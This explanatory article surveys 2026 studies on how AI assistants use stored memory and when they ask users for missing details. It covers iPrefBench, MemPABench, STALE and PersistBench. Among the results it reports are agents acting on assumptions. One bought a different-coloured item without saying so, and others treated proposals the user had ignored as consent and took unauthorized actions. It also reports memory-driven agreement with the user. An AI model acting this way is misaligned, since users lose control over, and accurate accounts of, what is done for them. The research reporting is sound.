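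The reply therefore combines memory for the equipment, a web search for compatibility and a guess about the strobe. The guess does little harm because ChatGPT states it and the user still has to place the order. If ChatGPT had bought the trigger without mentioning the guess, the user might have discovered the mistake only when the parcel arrived.

Sometimes an assistant has no good basis even for a guess. Khemani's ChatGPT profile recorded trips to both Thailand and Turkey in overlapping periods of 2025. He had used ChatGPT to compare the two countries, then settled on Thailand with his partner in person, so no chat contained the decision. His email held the flight and hotel bookings, but ChatGPT did not use them to correct the profile even after he connected the account. The overlapping dates could have prompted it to ask which trip he had taken, but it kept both trips in the profile.

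### A test of when to infer and when to ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) measures how well AI agents tell these situations apart. The researchers, from Ohio State University and Apple, wrote 130 short requests for agents to carry out on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery, whose log of 3,051 past events includes restaurant bookings, workouts, payments and messages. The agent reads the whole log before it starts, and it can also send questions to a simulated Jordan, played by Claude Sonnet 5, which is told to answer only what the agent asks.

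Each missing detail is either inferable, meaning the user's history is enough to settle it, or ask-only, meaning no stored history contains it and only the user can supply it. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is inferable, while the time and party size are ask-only. The average task has about two inferable details and 0.9 ask-only ones, and 76 of the 130 tasks have at least one ask-only detail.

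In another task, Jordan went to a show, a friend paid for both tickets, and the agent has to send the friend Jordan's share. One agent found no record of the purchase in the payment app, so it asked which friend had paid and then how much to send. Both questions were necessary because the log contained neither answer.

Human reviewers edited the log wherever it gave mixed evidence for an inferable detail, to keep inferable details distinct from ask-only ones. Where possible, they also made the correct answer to an ask-only detail differ from the app's default value. Both choices make the scores easier to interpret but the test less like daily life. Outside the test, agents may do worse at inference because real histories are messier, and failing to ask may do less harm because real defaults are often right.

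Two measures describe how well an agent asks, both calculated over the whole benchmark:

- recall = ask-only details the agent asked about ÷ all ask-only details
- precision = ask-only details the agent asked about ÷ all the pieces of information it requested

Suppose an agent handling the restaurant booking asks which restaurant Jordan means and what time to book. It has covered one of the two details it can get only by asking, so its recall is 1/2. One of its two questions was necessary, so its precision is also 1/2. If it asks about the time twice, precision drops to 1/3. An agent that never asks has a recall of zero, and one that asks about everything has low precision.

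### Agents that act well and ask too little

Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each agent had performed the required actions, such as making a reservation, and whether it had chosen the right details for Jordan. A task counted as a success only if every action and detail was right. Sonnet 5 was also one of the seven agents tested, so it graded its own work. It agreed with human graders on about 96% of individual criteria, and with a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, about as often.

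| Agent | Tasks fully right | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
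| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks fully right. It could make the reservation, but often for the wrong time or number of people. No agent asked about more than roughly 44% of the details that only Jordan could supply. The agents sent 0.08 to 0.35 messages per task, and 23% to 40% of what they requested was unnecessary.

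Ning and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is recognizing which details the history doesn't settle. Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The agents had permission to ask, since their instructions told them to do so when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently. They also phrased their questions clearly, scoring between 94% and 100% for message quality.

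The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable. A sold-out notice appears on the screen, but nothing there shows that the party size is Jordan's to decide. The agents didn't always ask, even when the obstacle was visible. One agent, asked to reorder Jordan's cream-colored tumbler, bought a pink one and didn't mention the change.

The test has one invented user, and its seven agents don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. It is also easier than commercial use in one respect, because the agents read the complete log. A commercial assistant usually works from a profile or retrieved passages, so the information needed to infer a detail may never reach the model.

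### More history, fewer questions

Ning and colleagues also varied how much of the log the agent could see. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 past events that best matched the request. Seeing the full log brought no further improvement. Matching on the request was enough here, unlike in the hotel example, probably because most of these requests name the subject that matters. For example, a request for the usual restaurant matches past reservations.

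More history also cut out needless questions. The agent could see which restaurant Jordan usually went to, for example, so it didn't have to ask. But it also asked for fewer of the details it could get only by asking. Qwen3.8-27B's recall of those details fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full log, even though the extra history contained none of the answers.

The agent's written reasoning suggests why it guessed. Ning and colleagues found that it often considered asking but then argued itself into a guess, sometimes by reading too much into past behavior. For example, a log full of dinners for two makes two a plausible party size for tomorrow, but it can't show whom Jordan has invited.

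Although recall fell, the share of ask-only details that the agent got right barely changed as the history grew, so the agent may have made up for some of the missing questions with lucky guesses. The fall still matters for memory as a substitute for asking, because memory led the agent to skip some questions whose answers weren't in memory, as well as questions whose answers were.

### Four ways to get a detail wrong

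The researchers read all 175 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and sorted the mistakes about personal details by where the answer had to come from and whether the agent noticed there was something to decide.

| | Only the user could supply the detail | The history could settle the detail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice the choice | Silent default | Missed inference |
| The agent noticed and chose wrongly | Silent guess | Wrong inference |

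A silent default occurs when the agent accepts whatever the app has filled in. One agent, asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", used the travel dates already on the form and never treated them as Jordan's decision to make.

Guessing silently is a more deliberate mistake. Jordan asked for a ride with friends, and the agent realized it didn't know how many people were going. It assumed no more than four and booked a car that seated four passengers, but the group had five people.

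An agent misses an inference when it overlooks a habit recorded in the log. For example, Jordan always picks a type of seating when booking a restaurant, and chooses the bar at Japanese pubs. The agent booked a table at one of these pubs but left the seating at "No Preference". It also accepted the default party size of two when Jordan wanted three.

In the example of a wrong inference, Jordan asked the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout". The agent relied on a long record of morning runs and started recording a run, but Jordan had switched to cycling during the past month.

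The four mistakes need different remedies. A profile that includes Jordan's seating habits might prevent the missed inference, and one that tracks recent changes might prevent the wrong inference. Neither profile would have shown how many friends were coming along, so the agent needed to ask.

### Making the agent ask first

Ning and colleagues then added a step before the agent could use the phone. The agent had to study the request and the log, list the choices that depended on Jordan and that it couldn't determine from the log, and ask about each one.

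| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 with the added step | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B with the added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

The step raised Sonnet 5's success rate by nearly 15 points, enough to overtake Opus 5 without the step. It also increased unnecessary questions from about one in every seven tasks to about one per task, based on the recall and precision figures. The step made the agent look for open choices but didn't make it much better at judging which ones the log had already settled.

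Requiring an assistant to ask a question before acting doesn't always help. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026), simulated users with different backgrounds rephrased 74 web tasks in their own words. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question first, its average completion score on the rephrased requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. Showing it the user's profile didn't restore the lost performance either. When nine models could choose whether to ask, only 24% of their 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

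The two results are compatible. The added step in iPrefBench had the agent look for specific gaps, while GPT-6 Astra could satisfy its rule with any question. The profiles in PersonaCUABench also covered traits such as age, education and income, which rarely determine a missing date or price. Missing information was also a smaller part of the problem in PersonaCUABench. In 60% of the cases where rephrasing lowered the score, the agent had acted on what the user told it and still got something wrong. Only 17% resulted entirely from requirements the user never mentioned.

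Users also differ in how many extra questions they will accept. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) treats this as a preference that an assistant should remember, and distinguishes people who want it to fill gaps with safe defaults, people who want all its questions at once and people who prefer one question at a time. But a user who prefers no questions will get a default for every detail the assistant could learn only by asking. That may be fine for a seat at the bar, but a default number of passengers could lead the assistant to book a car for four when five people are travelling.

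## How much asking and searching memory saves

An assistant that remembers a fact may ask the user fewer questions, need fewer conversation turns, take fewer actions (such as taps on a phone or searches of a folder), and read less. Reducing one of these can increase another. An assistant that opens three emails to find the user's usual restaurant spares the user a question but takes three more actions. If it loads a long profile instead, it takes fewer actions but may read more.

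Few experiments measure more than two of these. Ning and colleagues counted questions in their phone test and found that more history cut needless questions but also some necessary ones. Other researchers have measured turns, actions and reading, and found mostly modest savings.

### Fewer corrections, slightly shorter conversations

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory shortens conversations by pairing assistants with 100 simulated users. Each user had three preferences about the form of the help, such as numbered steps or a one-line summary at the end. Each user brought 20 problems, one per session, from each of five collections covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. Only the user could see the problem, so the assistant had to ask about it. Whenever a reply went against a preference, the user stopped and told the assistant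 to redo it.

Assistants with memory wrote notes on the user's preferences after each session and read those notes at the start of the next. The table gives averages without memory, then with it.

| Model | Corrections per session | Messages per session | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.98 → 1.96 | 15.96 → 14.53 | 41.8% → 46.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.00 → 2.65 | 15.42 → 14.17 | 42.4% → 45.5% |
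| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 → 2.11 | 15.65 → 14.91 | 34.0% → 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.67 → 2.62 | 14.81 → 14.70 | 36.2% → 35.2% |

Llama 3.3 70B gained the most, with about a third fewer corrections and 9% fewer messages. Most of its improvement came in the first five sessions. The gain depends heavily on what the assistant writes down. Qwen 2.5 7B gained almost nothing until the researchers trained it to write more complete notes. After that, it needed 2.01 corrections per session and solved 39.6% of the problems.

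These results show that memory can save users from repeating themselves, but not that it reduces the need for questions. Mehri and colleagues counted corrections rather than questions, and every session brought a new problem that no earlier session could have explained. The simulated users were also stricter than most people. They refused to use a helpful answer until it had the right form, whereas a real user who wanted bullet points might read the paragraph anyway. The message count also leaves out the computing that memory needs, which here included an extra model call at every turn to select relevant notes.

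Nineteen people then tried assistants with and without memory for three sessions each. In coding, the median conversation in the first session took 8 turns with either assistant. By the third session, it took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. When the sessions mixed writing, mathematics and coding, the third-session medians were 4 turns with memory and 8 without. Part of that gap must have another cause, because conversations with memory were also shorter in the first session (6 turns against 8), when there was nothing yet to remember. Participants also said that preferences the assistant had learned worked less well than preferences they restated.

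### Faster phone tasks

*PSPA-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents that operate Android phones. The agents used 22 everyday apps on behalf of invented users with different tastes and habits. The study compared each agent's performance with and without experience from an earlier batch of tasks. Only the three agents that keep a memory from one task to the next improved consistently. The table gives their changes on tasks of medium complexity. The figures for time and cost are rough percentages of each agent's usual average.

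| Agent | Steps completed | Steps that depend on a preference | Time | Cost of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | +3.5 points | +3.3 points | −12% | −4% |
| Mobile-Agent V2 | +4.5 points | +4.0 points | −7% | −2% |
| Mobile-Agent E | +6.7 points | +3.7 points | −10% | −2% |

Agents without lasting memory also changed speed between the two runs, but by less than half as much, so the speedup is probably real. On the most complex tasks, the speedup shrank to between 4% and 6%. Cost savings were small everywhere, with Mobile-Agent E saving about three cents on a task that cost $1.40.

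The benchmark doesn't count taps, searches or questions, so an agent may have finished sooner because it took fewer steps or because it spent less time on each one. The instructions in these runs also made clear what the user wanted, so the agent had little need to remember anything about the user. Much of the gain probably came from learning how the apps work. Mobile-Agent E, for example, turns its past actions into shortcuts. A shortcut to a shopping app's price filter would save time for any user, even if the agent knew nothing about them.

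### What a standing file saves a coding agent

Programming is a good place to count what an agent does and reads, because logs record the files it opens and the commands it runs. Many projects keep a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes how the code is organized and how to build and test it. A coding agent reads this file at the start of every session, much as an assistant loads a profile. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such files in 26% of 22,854 popular, active projects.

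An agent that starts with a file describing the project should have less to look for. Researchers have tested this by running agents on the same tasks with and without the file, and their results conflict. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the file made an agent faster. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) reported that it made agents take more steps and cost more. Khatri (2026) tried to reconcile these results in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* and found almost no effect.

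| | Lulla and colleagues | Gloaguen and colleagues | Khatri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Codex | Claude Code, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | Claude Code, Codex |
| Tasks | 124 small changes in 10 projects | 438 tasks in 23 projects | 17 tasks in 3 projects |
| Authors of the files | Developers | Developers or the agents themselves | Developers |
| Time | Median down 29% | Not reported | Codex: within 4% |
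| Steps or tool calls | Not reported | Up by 2.5 to 3.9 per task | Codex: 32 with or without the file |
| Tokens or cost | Median output down 17%, median input up 3% | Cost up about 20% | Codex: output within 4% |
| Tasks solved | Not scored | No significant change | No significant change |

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured the agent's running time and token use, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured its steps and cost in dollars. An agent can finish sooner without reading less, and in Lulla and colleagues' runs the median amount of text the model read rose slightly.

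The tasks and files differed too. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines and kept only projects whose files covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed much larger changes, and the agents themselves wrote many of the files in their study. The agents did worse with those files than with files written by developers.

The choice of agent can't explain everything, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex. Their closest match to the January experiment was Codex running GPT-5.2 with developers' files. With the files, steps per task rose from 12.1 to 13.6 and cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54, though the margins of error are wide.

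Khatri offers another explanation, which could explain the conflicting results about success. On six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, one agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, while the other always passed or always failed. A task can show whether a file helps only if the agent's results on it vary. This can't explain the conflict over time and cost, since Lulla and colleagues didn't score success at all.

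According to the logs, the extra cost came from agents with a file running more tests, searching more and reading more. They also followed the file's instructions, using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. But they didn't reach the code they needed to change any sooner, even though most of the files included an overview of the project. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, searched for the file and read it several times when the file's text was already in the context window.

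Information that is slow to discover did seem to save work. One project in Khatri's test had a file with a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished almost a quarter sooner. This result comes from five tasks, and Khatri found it only when looking back through the logs. Still, the warning plausibly helped because an agent can list a project's folders in a second but has to wait 20 minutes to learn that the tests are slow. A personal assistant may likewise save little by storing what it could look up almost at once.

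### Remembering how the user wants to be asked

An assistant could also save the user trouble by remembering when to ask. *Why Bother Me Again?* tests this with a benchmark called MemPABench, and the results are poor. The benchmark covers 14 preferences about how a user wants to be helped, including whether the assistant should get approval before it acts, whether it should contact the user unprompted, and how much of its reasoning it should show. Each preference has two or three options, and the same user may want one at work and another in private life.

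The researchers based four simulated users on characters from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. They changed names and places so that a model couldn't recognize the characters. Each user had 99 sessions with an agent over four simulated months. In 94 of them, the agent worked on a live task, and the user reacted to what it did without naming the preferred option. The other five replayed scripted events in which the agent's actions led the user to change a preference. For example, a user might start to require approval after the agent had sent a message too early.

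At the end, each agent took 28 short tests per user, one for every preference at work and one for every preference in private life. In each test, it had to choose an option using only its memory. The researchers ran every test three times, with four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The study also compared four memory systems. File memory condenses old conversations into one document, which the agent reads in full. The other three retrieve items that resemble the user's latest message. Simple RAG searches the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS search memories extracted from them.

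| Memory | Right option chosen | Right both at work and in private life | Right both before and after a change | Preference carried into the wrong part of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% | 26.9% |

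The second and fourth columns of figures cover only preferences that differ between work and private life, and the third covers only preferences that changed. Choosing at random would score 45.2% in the first column.

After four months of use, the three retrieval systems (Simple RAG, Mem0 and MemOS) were no better than having no memory. In a sample of the agents' choices, a relevant preference was in context for 7 of 334 made with retrieval and 60 of 111 made with file memory. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted at work. All four systems had stored the objection. When a similar situation came up, Simple RAG retrieved the old reminder but not the objection to it, and Mem0 and MemOS retrieved only other past events. With all three, the agent contacted the user again. The agent with file memory had read the objection and did not contact the user.

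But agents with file memory often applied a preference where it didn't belong. One user asked the agent to handle one task at a time in a private matter, and the agent recorded this in its file as a general rule. At work, the same user wanted all the topics dealt with together, yet three of the four models took them one by one in every repetition. The drop in the second column, from 21.8% to 14.4%, could be due to chance, since it rests on only 18 pairs of preferences. The rise in the last column is too large to be due to chance.

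Preferences about what the agent did were also harder to get right than preferences about how its replies read. Without memory, agents chose the right action 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. File memory raised this to 54%.

Mehri and colleagues found clearer gains. In their test, even Mem0 reduced corrections for Llama 3.3 70B from 2.98 to 2.19 per session. The results probably differ because their users stated each preference outright, insisted on it and never changed it, while the users in MemPABench only reacted. Real users presumably do some of both. Four users based on sitcom characters are also a narrow sample, and a system that searched specifically for preferences might do better than one that searches for whatever resembles the last message.

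### Why a correct memory may change nothing

The researchers also ran MemPABench with the right preference and its definition in the agent's context, so that storage or retrieval problems couldn't affect the results. The agents then chose the right option about 99% of the time, but they didn't always act on it. Agents that had chosen correctly also behaved accordingly in 95% of cases for 25 of the options and 60% for the other five.

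Those five are giving short answers, hiding the reasoning, offering a single solution, asking for all missing information at once, and asking for it one item at a time. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then gave three reasons in a section headed "Why that day:". Agents that were supposed to ask for missing information mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions.

The researchers attribute this to the models' existing tendencies. When an agent chose wrongly for a preference that had changed or that differed between work and private life, it usually made the choice it would have made without memory. An agent may therefore fill in a number even when the instruction "Ask me before you fill in a number" is saved in memory and present in its context.

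Facts about the task itself are easier to act on. Qin and colleagues tested agents on requests in which users leave out preferences and procedures they have mentioned before. Agents that received the correct memories completed 84% of the tasks involving apps, compared with 15% to 26% with the memory built into three existing agents, including Claude Code. Memory could save users a lot of repetition if it reliably supplied the right facts, but it seldom does yet.

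An assistant may also skip a question it should have asked, which would look like a saving in a count of questions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether agents can tell what a user has accepted from what they only proposed. Suppose an assistant suggests a table at seven and the user moves on without answering. If the suggestion goes into memory, it can later look like the user's instruction. In Hermes and OpenJarvis, two personal agents running a Qwen model, turning memory on increased false assumptions of agreement by 14 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

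### A search that ends and a record that stays

The four savings also don't account for privacy. Suppose an assistant searches the user's mailbox for "reservation" to find the usual restaurant. It opens a dozen messages, including a clinic's appointment notice and a friend's account of a divorce. It needed only one line, and it will read the messages again for the next booking. But it doesn't need to keep any of them, so the company can discard what the assistant read once the table is booked.

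When the restaurant's name is in memory, the assistant reads one short entry instead of searching the mailbox, so each booking exposes less personal information. But the assistant may have had to search the mailbox once to learn the name, and the entry stays on file between bookings. Storing it saves about fifty searches a year for a user who eats at the restaurant every Friday, but only one for a user who goes once a year.

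A search can also leave a record, and often does, as when emails that Gemini uses in a chat remain in the chat history. If that history then feeds a stored profile, the assistant has both read more than it needed and kept a lasting record of the user. The company can prevent this only by deleting the search results afterward, or at least keeping them out of the material it uses for memory.

It also matters whether the information is already recorded elsewhere. The restaurant's name is already in the mailbox, so storing it creates a second copy that the user has to find and delete separately. If the user has only mentioned a fear of flying in conversation, a memory entry may be the first record of it. An assistant that asks about it when booking a trip and then forgets the answer leaves no record, but has to ask again next time.

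The information that saved work in these experiments was mostly impersonal, such as how to format an answer, how to get around an app, or how long a set of tests takes. None of the experiments measured whether storing something as sensitive as a diagnosis reduces asking or searching. A wheelchair user may still want an assistant to remember that they use a wheelchair when it books hotels. The main benefit would be getting a room they can use without explaining their disability each time, most of which a count of turns or taps would miss.

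## Where a stored profile falls short of shared knowledge

Remembering a fact about a user can spare an assistant from having to ask for it, even if the user doesn't know the assistant has it. But a fact is common ground only if both sides know they share it. A stored profile differs from common ground because the user can't see all of it, it goes out of date, and assistants apply parts of it where they don't belong.

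### A profile only one side can read

In Clark and Marshall's account, mutual knowledge depends on evidence that is open to both people, such as a candle on the table between them. A memory entry usually isn't open to both the assistant and the user. Suppose ChatGPT has inferred a user's usual restaurant from three old chats. The name is in the profile, but the user has no reason to believe it is there, so they can't tell whether "my usual restaurant" will be enough to identify it.

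Users may wrongly assume that the assistant has forgotten a name and spend a few seconds typing it again. If they wrongly assume that it remembers the name, they will leave it out, and the assistant will have to search, ask or guess.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares how companion and assistant systems record memories, notes that users often don't fully understand what these systems retain. Remembering their own chats well wouldn't fully solve this, because some systems also store their own conclusions about the user. One system, GAIA, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence, so that its guesses don't come to be treated as facts.

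*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes a model of explanation in which an AI system likewise can't tell directly which of its knowledge the user shares. It can treat facts the user has stated as shared, and it gains some evidence about other facts when it uses them and the interaction goes well. By that standard, the restaurant's name is closer to common ground once the assistant has booked a table there and the user has gone to dinner.

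The one-sidedness matters less during the booking than before it, when the user decides what to leave out, and after it, if the user has to work out why the assistant booked the wrong place.

### What showing the memory repairs

A readable summary helps users decide what to leave out of a request, because they can check it first. If the restaurant is listed, the user knows that ChatGPT has it, but if it isn't, ChatGPT may still have it, because OpenAI's summary doesn't cover everything that ChatGPT can use. Most people are also unlikely to open a settings page before asking ChatGPT to book a table.

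Since January 2026, ChatGPT has listed the past chats it used to answer a question, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. A user who gets an odd recommendation can open the chat behind it and may find an old plan or a question asked for a friend. But the list may be incomplete, and it appears only with the reply, too late to help the user write the request.

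A stored profile comes closest to common ground when the assistant states what it assumes about the user. In OpenAI's photography example, ChatGPT begins by naming the user's equipment. Both sides can then refer to it, and a user who has sold one of the strobes can say so before buying a trigger for it. Clark and Brennan call this a presentation, but it covers only the facts ChatGPT mentions, and the user still has to read and accept them.

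### When silence counts as agreement

Acceptance is hard to recognize because users often don't reply to an assistant's proposals. In a sample of WildChat conversations, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24%. An assistant will therefore often be wrong if it treats silence as agreement, but will ask many needless questions if it requires an explicit yes.

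The paper's main experiment avoids the ambiguous cases. In each of its 160 scenarios, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts the proposal in one version of the history and ignores it in another. Weeks later, a sales pitch arrives. The assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second, and it scores a point only if it gets both right.

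Four models scored between 3% and 14% with the complete history in context, and the best score with any of four memory systems was 23%. Part of the reason is that stored profiles can contain instructions the user never gave. When the personal agents Hermes and OpenJarvis kept a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as a confirmed fact in 86% to 100% of cases.

A DeepSeek model that reasoned before acting scored 7% when given only the text of the proposals and 73% when also told whether the user had accepted each one. The researchers then built a separate ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and added a check before any consequential action. With one memory system, this reduced a Qwen model's rate of unauthorized actions from 44% to 8%. The ledger makes a profile more like common ground, but only for arrangements the user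 and assistant have discussed.

### A user who has already flown home

A profile can also become wrong when the user's life changes. An assistant with outdated memory is like Bob in Clark and Marshall's film example, who has seen only the early edition of the newspaper.

In OpenAI's take-out example, a user who is back in California asks for something "still open" tonight, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore because its memory is outdated. It is 5:19 in the morning in Singapore, when few people would say "tonight", but ChatGPT doesn't use this clue. The outdated memory also affects the follow-up, in which ChatGPT offers to narrow the list if the user names the nearest station on Singapore's metro.

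With revised memory, ChatGPT first says which area it will search. A user who is traveling again can correct the area, which also offers some protection against outdated memory.

Facts without an end date, like the cough that ChatGPT recorded as persistent, are harder to revise than facts about a trip. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant gave the example of a cold from weeks earlier. Another wanted the companion to remember a temporary mood for a week at most, if at all.

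Users usually don't know when an assistant last revised a particular entry in their profile. A friend's knowledge of them also goes out of date, but they know when they last spoke to the friend and can mention what has happened since.

### Changes the user never announces

Sometimes an assistant can learn that a user's circumstances have changed only from a remark about something else. Suppose a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but a plan for that week's commute should take the injury into account. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict.

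They built 400 such cases and placed each pair of statements in a long history of unrelated chats. In half the cases, both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as with the broken leg. Each case has three tests:

- a direct question about whether the old fact still holds;
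- a request that assumes it does, such as a bicycle maintenance plan for someone who "rides every day";
- a request that depends on the change but mentions neither fact, such as a commuting plan.

The table averages the two kinds of case. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems running on GPT-4o mini, while the other rows are models given the history in context.

| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Request that depends on the change | Overall |
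|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it failed to challenge 78% of the requests that assumed such a fact was still true. This weakness matters for short requests because they rely on unstated assumptions.

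Some of these failures are debatable. A user who says they ride every day may be right even if their chat history suggests otherwise. In another of the paper's examples, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. This counts in the test as evidence that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on vacation. A careful assistant would ask before changing the entry.

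When LightMem stored a new statement, it found the related old one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to address this. When new information arrives, CUPMEM keeps, replaces or retires each related entry, or marks the current state as unknown. It also looks for entries that the change might affect indirectly.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, but it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests that depended on a change in the user's circumstances without mentioning it. Retiring the cycling entry can stop an assistant from planning a bike ride, but the assistant still has to figure out how someone with a broken leg should get to work.

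### Finding the entry to replace

Before a system can replace an old fact, it has to recognize that the new one is about the same thing. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) give the example of a daily meeting with a colleague, Alex, that moves from 9:30 to 10:45. They tested a common method that labels each changeable fact and keeps only the latest value under each label active.

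With the method in place, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value. Without it, 70.3% did, usually next to the current one. That figure is high partly because the test revised 80% of the facts it tracked, which is probably more than most users would. The researchers then introduced labeling errors on purpose:

| Error | Result when the error rate was 20% |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't link a new value to the old one | 37% of prompts contain an outdated value |
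| The system links a new value to the wrong fact | 22.5% of prompts have lost a value that was still current |

After a meeting is rescheduled, a system that revises memory too cautiously keeps the old time, and one that revises too freely may overwrite it with the time of a different meeting. When language models assigned labels in ordinary conversations without a prepared list, they linked at most 6.2% of revisions to the facts they replaced. Those results don't measure ChatGPT's background process, which rewrites a whole profile and may not use labels. But any process has to match revisions to the facts they replace, and none can update an entry to reflect a change that doesn't appear in its sources.

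### Facts that stray into unrelated subjects

An assistant can also misuse a stored fact even when the fact is current and the user knows the assistant has it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, first released in February 2026) tested 18 models on 500 pairs of a memory profile and a request. The model receives all 4 to 16 memories in a profile, as it would in an assistant that loads a profile into every chat.

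In 200 of the pairs, the profile includes irrelevant facts from another part of the user's life, such as memories of schooling when the question is about health. In another 100, the model needs something in the profile to answer well, so it can't succeed by ignoring memory. A language model graded the answers. On the 200 pairs with irrelevant facts, each model answered three times and failed if any answer used memory in a clearly inappropriate way.

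| Model | Let an unrelated memory influence an answer | Failed to make full use of a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 16.5% |

The median of 53% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in daily use, because the researchers used an automated search to find pairs that made models fail, then kept those that also made models outside the search fail. In a check with five models, this selection raised the failure rate by about 15 percentage points. Counting the worst of three answers raised it further.

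However, the failures did depend on what was in memory. When the researchers swapped profiles at random between requests, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. Models were most likely to fail when a memory and a request seemed connected, for instance by a shared phrase or broad theme. Some answers also attributed the user's traits to another person. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* similarly reported that the AI had put their academic details into material about someone else.

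The remaining 200 pairs tested whether a stored belief made the model agree with the user when the request called for a neutral answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%. It fell substantially when the researchers turned memory off, so the profile caused much, but not all, of the problem.

Claude Opus 4.5's results show that a model can use relevant memories well without constantly bringing up irrelevant ones. Across the 18 models, skill at using relevant memories was only weakly related to skill at leaving out irrelevant ones.

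### A comic tone in a loan application

Common ground exists between particular people. A user and an assistant may both know that the user likes to be called Rambo, but the user's insurance agent doesn't. This matters when the assistant writes to someone on the user's behalf.

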